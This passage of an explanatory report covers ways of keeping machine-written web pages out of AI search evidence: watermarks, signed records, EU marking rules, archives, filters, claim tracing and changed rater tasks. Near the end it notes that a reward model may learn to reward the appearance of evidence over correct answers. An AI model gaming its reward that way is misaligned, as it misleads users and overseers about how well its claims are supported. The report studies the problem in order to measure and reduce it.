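S is the sum of the scores, N is the number of scores, and μ and σ are the expected mean and standard deviation of each score without a watermark. Both are 0.5 for a score that is 0 or 1.

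In a simplified watermark with only one round, if the two candidates are different tokens, the winner scores 1 three quarters of the time, because it scores 0 only when both candidates do. If they are the same token, it scores 1 half the time. If the candidates differ 40% of the time, the average score is 0.6. A text of 200 tokens then has a total of about 120, instead of the 100 expected from unmarked text, and Z is 2.8. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 430 times. With 50 tokens, Z is 1.4, which unmarked text would reach about once in 13 times. Real systems use more rounds and so get more evidence from each token, but they still need a reasonably long text.

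The watermark is weakest in factual statements, where circular evidence does the most harm. Anthropic notes that only "Mathematica" can follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so the watermark has no choice to influence. If the candidates in the simplified example differ only 10% of the time, as they might in a dry factual passage, 200 tokens give a Z of 0.7, which is no evidence of a watermark. The year in a sentence about a bridge may carry no watermark even if the surrounding text does.

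Editing weakens the watermark further. With a four-token seed, changing one token spoils the scores of that token and the next four. If an editor replaces one token in ten at random, about 59% of the scores remain intact, and Z falls from 2.8 to 1.7. *Watermarking* (2026) confirms that SynthID-Text is easier to detect in longer and less predictable text and harder to detect after paraphrasing. Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes the mark.

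Marking the text seems to reduce its quality only a little. DeepMind compared users' ratings of about 20 million Gemini responses and found no statistically significant difference between marked and unmarked ones. According to Nature Asia, that test used a mode designed to preserve quality, and a second mode makes the mark stronger but slightly lowers quality.

False alarms would be a bigger problem for a search engine. If one in 430 unmarked texts passes the threshold, a million unmarked pages would produce about 2,300 false alarms. A stricter threshold would avoid most of these but miss more short articles. *TextSeal* uses the significance test instead of SynthID-Text's trained detector because that detector's results depend on the texts it learned from, and a false positive could amount to a wrongful accusation.

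A watermark is unusually well suited to finding self-authored references. Testing for it requires a key, which the answering model's developer has. The developer could test every page its search tool returns and remove, or at least label, those its own model wrote. It could not recognise another company's text this way, even if both models had learned the same mistake from the same guidebook.

A watermark also doesn't show that the model was the source of a claim. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that one can appear on human writing that Claude only proofread, formatted or translated. Proofreading usually changes too few words for the watermark to be detected, but in a translation the model chooses every word. A developer who discarded all watermarked pages would therefore lose an accurate translation of the town's own records along with the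 travel article.

### Signed records

Images and other files can carry a signed provenance record instead. The usual standard is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that maintains it. Software records what made or edited the file in the file's metadata and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the file after signing.

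Text copied from a chat window has no metadata to carry the signature. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that even an image can lose its record when someone takes a screenshot or saves it in another format. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reports that C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026 but that adoption was uneven, so a missing record is very weak evidence that a person made the content.

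Signed records may be more useful for identifying good evidence than for catching machine-written text. If the town's archive signed its scan of the opening ceremony's programme, a search system could confirm that the scan came from the archive, but it would still have to assess whether the archive was reliable.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in machine-readable form. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, changed the timetable, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that older systems had until 2 December 2026. That date has now passed. Companies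 that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is voluntary and had about 190 signatories by the end of July. Companies that sign can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while others have to show that their own methods are adequate. Under the code, most content needs both a watermark and signed metadata. Free-form text needs only the watermark, and only above 200 tokens, which is roughly 150 words according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). A chatbot's one-sentence answer about when a bridge opened is too short to need a watermark.

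Signatories must also offer a way to detect their marks. For free-form text, they may restrict access to verified users such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, because the results are less reliable. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview for groups like these and for some companies that need to check their own output. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detection tools work together, for example through a shared service or a public signal of which detector to use. Until then, a search company that wanted to screen for every provider's text would have to arrange access with each one.

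The code makes detectors that work without a mark, such as Pangram, optional because they are not yet mature enough to meet the legal standard. It also lets companies log their output, though a log alone would not satisfy the law. With a log, a developer could recognise a self-authored reference more directly, by comparing a retrieved page with its model's past answers. But this would mean storing what the model wrote for millions of people, and the code requires privacy safeguards, limited retention and user control over what a company logs.

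The marking duty does not cover text generated before 2 August 2026, according to Geekweek's *Unia rozszerza zakazy dla AI. Gigantyczne kary za łamanie przepisów*, a Polish news report. More than three and a half years of machine-written pages will therefore stay on the web unmarked.

Watermarks also cover new text unevenly. Anthropic lists watermarks for its current models and several older ones, but says the mark may be unreliable on some of the older ones if a customer changes the settings that control how the model picks words. A content farm could easily change those settings. In early September 2026, OpenAI's help page *EU AI Act* listed watermarks for images and audio but none for text.

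Publishers have a separate duty to disclose machine-written text on matters of public interest. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains that the duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An editor who read the travel article without checking the year would probably meet that condition. The duty might not cover the article anyway, since the date of a bridge may not be a matter of public interest.

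### Excluding pages

Since most existing machine-written pages have no mark, a developer may prefer to restrict what the model can search. The strictest option is a *frozen archive*, a collection of pages copied before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Common Crawl and the Internet Archive both hold such copies. The date of the copy matters more than the date on the page, because a publisher can rewrite an old article with AI and leave its date unchanged.

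An archive of this kind contains very little machine-written text, but it does contain mistakes that people had already copied from one another, such as the Brazilian aardvark. It also lacks everything that has happened since it was frozen. It would have excluded the blog posts behind the invented Google update that Lily Ray came across, but also Google's announcements of its real updates. On medical questions, an old page may recommend a treatment that doctors have since abandoned.

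A developer could keep the live web and use the archive as a check. If a question concerns something that happened long before 2022, and an answer appears only on pages published since 2022, the answer deserves suspicion. Eric Randall used much the same test on the aardvark nickname. The check takes one extra search. It works poorly for a bridge so obscure that nobody had written about it by 2022, because the archive would have nothing on the bridge even if the answer were true.

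A list of permitted domains keeps recent pages but loses minor sources. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's count of cited sources, the 25 most-cited domains had only about 5% of the pages that the detector flagged. A developer who allowed only those 25 would have removed nearly all the flagged pages, but also about three quarters of all citations. The list would exclude small local newspapers and specialist archives, which may be the only places with first-hand information about a bridge. Some machine-written articles would also remain, because well-known publishers use AI too.

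A longer list would leave out less evidence, but someone would have to review thousands of small sites, and a site can change after its review. The list works best for subjects where a few institutions produce most of the evidence, such as drug approvals or election results.

Detector filters are less drastic, but they work less well than their accuracy suggests. In the invented example of ten search results about the bridge, a pool that was 35% machine-written gave a 92% chance that at least one result would support the wrong year. Suppose the developer deletes every page that a detector flags, and the detector misses 31.4% of machine-written pages, as Pangram did in one test. The machine-written share of the pool falls to about 14%, but the chance that at least one result supports the wrong year is still 67%, and one is enough for a model searching for support. With no machine-written pages,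 the chance would be 18%.

Yu and colleagues propose screening pages before a search engine stores them, using lightweight filters based on perplexity or "provenance graphs" that flag fluent pages with few attributions. They also suggest looking for accounts or agents that systematically publish unreliable text, instead of judging each page separately. They tested none of these proposals. Filtering out fluent pages would remove some good writing, and a rule requiring attributions would be easy to satisfy, since adding citations is already a standard trick for making a page more visible to AI search.

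### Tracing claims to an origin

Marks and filters are about who wrote a page. For judging evidence, it matters more how the writer came to know the claim. An *origin* is a document, observation or dataset that did not take the claim from another text, such as the town's record of the ceremony or an engineer's measurement. A system that traced claims would go through these steps:

1. Find the passage on the cited page that makes the claim, and see what source it gives.
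2. Open that source and find where it got the claim.
3. Continue until the chain reaches an origin, returns to a page it has already visited, or ends at a page with no source.
4. Count the different origins, and give no credit for chains that loop or end without one.

Suppose five web pages give 1931 as the year a bridge opened. Three cite no source, one cites a travel site, and the fifth is the travel site itself, which cites a Wikipedia article that cites the travel site. None of the five leads to an original source for the date. Another page gives the year as 1913 and links to a scan of the town's record, which is an original source.

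Some recent systems do parts of this. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a program that applies rules from British legislation. A language model drafts each rule and tags it with the clause it came from, and a second program looks up the tag and attaches the exact words of the law. When a tag is missing or invalid, the program searches for a clause with a similar meaning, which is weaker evidence because the model may not have used that clause. Rules in legislation are unusually easy to trace because the text of an act is the origin of the rule.

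*TRACER* (2026) traces each sentence of an agent's answer to the tool call, such as a search, that supplied the information. Its evaluation checks that the agent made that call, that the source text appears in the result, and that the sentence quotes, condenses or reasonably follows from that text. These checks catch invented sources, but if the tool returned the travel article, an answer of 1931 would pass them all.

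*PaperTrail* (2026) extracts both the claims in a research paper and the evidence the paper gives for them, and matches these with the claims in a chatbot's answer. A reader can then see whether an answer rests on an experiment in the cited paper or only on a remark in its introduction. The project aimed to study how such a display affects people's trust, so it is mainly a tool for readers and doesn't count a claim's origins.

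The most useful test of automatic tracing is in *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examined numbers in papers written by AI research agents. The simplest method looks for the same value somewhere in the source material. It found nearly every traceable number, but it also accepted 87% to 95% of the numbers that came from the wrong source or from none, because values can match by coincidence. For example, the town's record may well contain the year 1931 because workers repainted the bridge then.

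Adding a score for the context around each number raised the method's precision (the share of accepted claims that were traceable) from 0.77 to 0.92, but the method then kept only 60% of the traceable claims. These figures are rough because one of the test samples had only 60 real claims. Still, a system strict enough to reject most bad chains will probably also reject many good ones.

Tracing across the open web is harder than either of these tasks, because many writers never say where they got a date. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, separates five things that existing systems often confuse: whether a citation is present, whether the source is relevant, whether it supports the claim, whether it contradicts the claim, and whether the answer omits evidence. It concludes that reliably tracing meaning is still an open problem once an agent has summarised, combined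 or reasoned about what it read.

A publisher can also invent an origin, as Thomas Germain did with his hot dog contest. A tracing system therefore has to open the supposed origin instead of just accepting its name. Some true claims will fail this check because their origin exists only on paper, so the system should report a claim whose origin it can't open as unconfirmed instead of false.

### Changing the rating task

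Raters can do some of this tracing themselves. WebGPT's contractors marked whether a claim had support and whether its source was trustworthy. A developer could add a question about where the page got the claim, with four possible answers:

- The page is itself the record, study or eyewitness account.
- The page names such an origin, and the rater has opened it.
- The page relies on another page that doesn't lead to an origin.
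- The page gives no source.

The raters' answers have to affect the reward directly, unlike the trustworthiness ratings in WebGPT. A developer could give credit for citation support only when the rater has found the claim's original source. The developer would also have to reward honest uncertainty, or the model would learn to avoid every question where the original source of the answer is hard to find.

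The Stanford fact checkers needed about three and a half minutes to find the firm behind minimumwage.com. If tracing each reference took that long, two answers with three references each would add 21 minutes to a ten-minute comparison, or about 7,500 hours across the 21,548 comparisons in WebGPT's dataset. Tracing the references in a random tenth of the comparisons would take about 750 hours, and the developer would at least learn how often raters were rewarding claims with no origin.

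A rater who asks a chatbot about the origin may get the original mistake back, so the developer should bar AI tools during these checks. Asking raters not to use them is not enough. In the Prolific experiment, a request combined with text that was hard to copy cut the use of language models by less than half. The developer would also have to give raters a search tool without AI Overviews or similar summaries, though it would still return some machine-written pages.

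To find raters who ignore the rule, the developer can mix in expert-checked questions that popular chatbots get wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that a careful rater fails such a question 20% of the time and a rater who relies on a chatbot fails it 80% of the time. If the developer reviews everyone who fails at least four of five such questions, it will catch about 74% of the chatbot users and wrongly suspect fewer than 1% of the careful raters. It should audit the busiest raters first. It also needs to replace the questions regularly, because chatbot developers correct known mistakes and raters talk to each other.

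The last change is to keep some questions whose answers the developer can verify without the web. A computer can check a calculation or run a piece of code, and the developer can commission a measurement or use records that have never been online. For each question, the developer gives the reward model a correct answer with plain citations and a wrong one with impressive citations. If the wrong answer scores higher, the reward model has learned to reward the appearance of evidence. This test measures the problem but doesn't fix it, and a reward model that does well on arithmetic may still do badly on local history.

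### One wrong date under each remedy

Suppose that in September 2026 a travel writer asks a chatbot when the bridge opened. It says 1931, and he uses that date in an article he writes himself. The county archive put a scan of the true record, from 1913, online in 2015. Months after his article is published, the same model searches for the date and finds both pages.

| Remedy | Does it stop 1931? | Main cost |
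|---|---|---|
| Watermark | No. The answer was too short to mark, and a person wrote the article | Little for the developer |
| Frozen archive | Yes. It has the scan but not the article | No information since 2022 |
| Permitted domains | Yes, if the list leaves out the travel site | No answer unless the list includes the county archive |
| Detector filter | No. It correctly passes a human-written article | Some good pages lost to false alarms |
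| Tracing | Yes. The article has no origin and the scan is one | Extra searches, and many true claims left unconfirmed |
| Raters who check origins | Yes, in training | About three and a half minutes for each reference |

If the writer had asked the model for a whole article and published it unchanged, the model's developer could have recognised its own watermark, and a detector would have had a fair chance of flagging the page. Watermarks and detectors work only when the model's text survives, whereas tracing gives the same result whether a person or a machine wrote the article.

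The case is harder if the 1913 record has never been online, because neither the frozen archive nor the permitted domains will contain it. Tracing still rejects 1931, but the best available answer is that the date is unconfirmed. A rater will reward that answer only if she is instructed to prefer it to a confident year with a citation.

Changing the rating task also works more slowly than the other remedies. A frozen archive or a tracing system could correct the answer the day the developer switched it on. When raters reject 1931, users see no change until the developer retrains the model, but what the model learns may carry over to other questions, including ones about bridges that no rater looked up.
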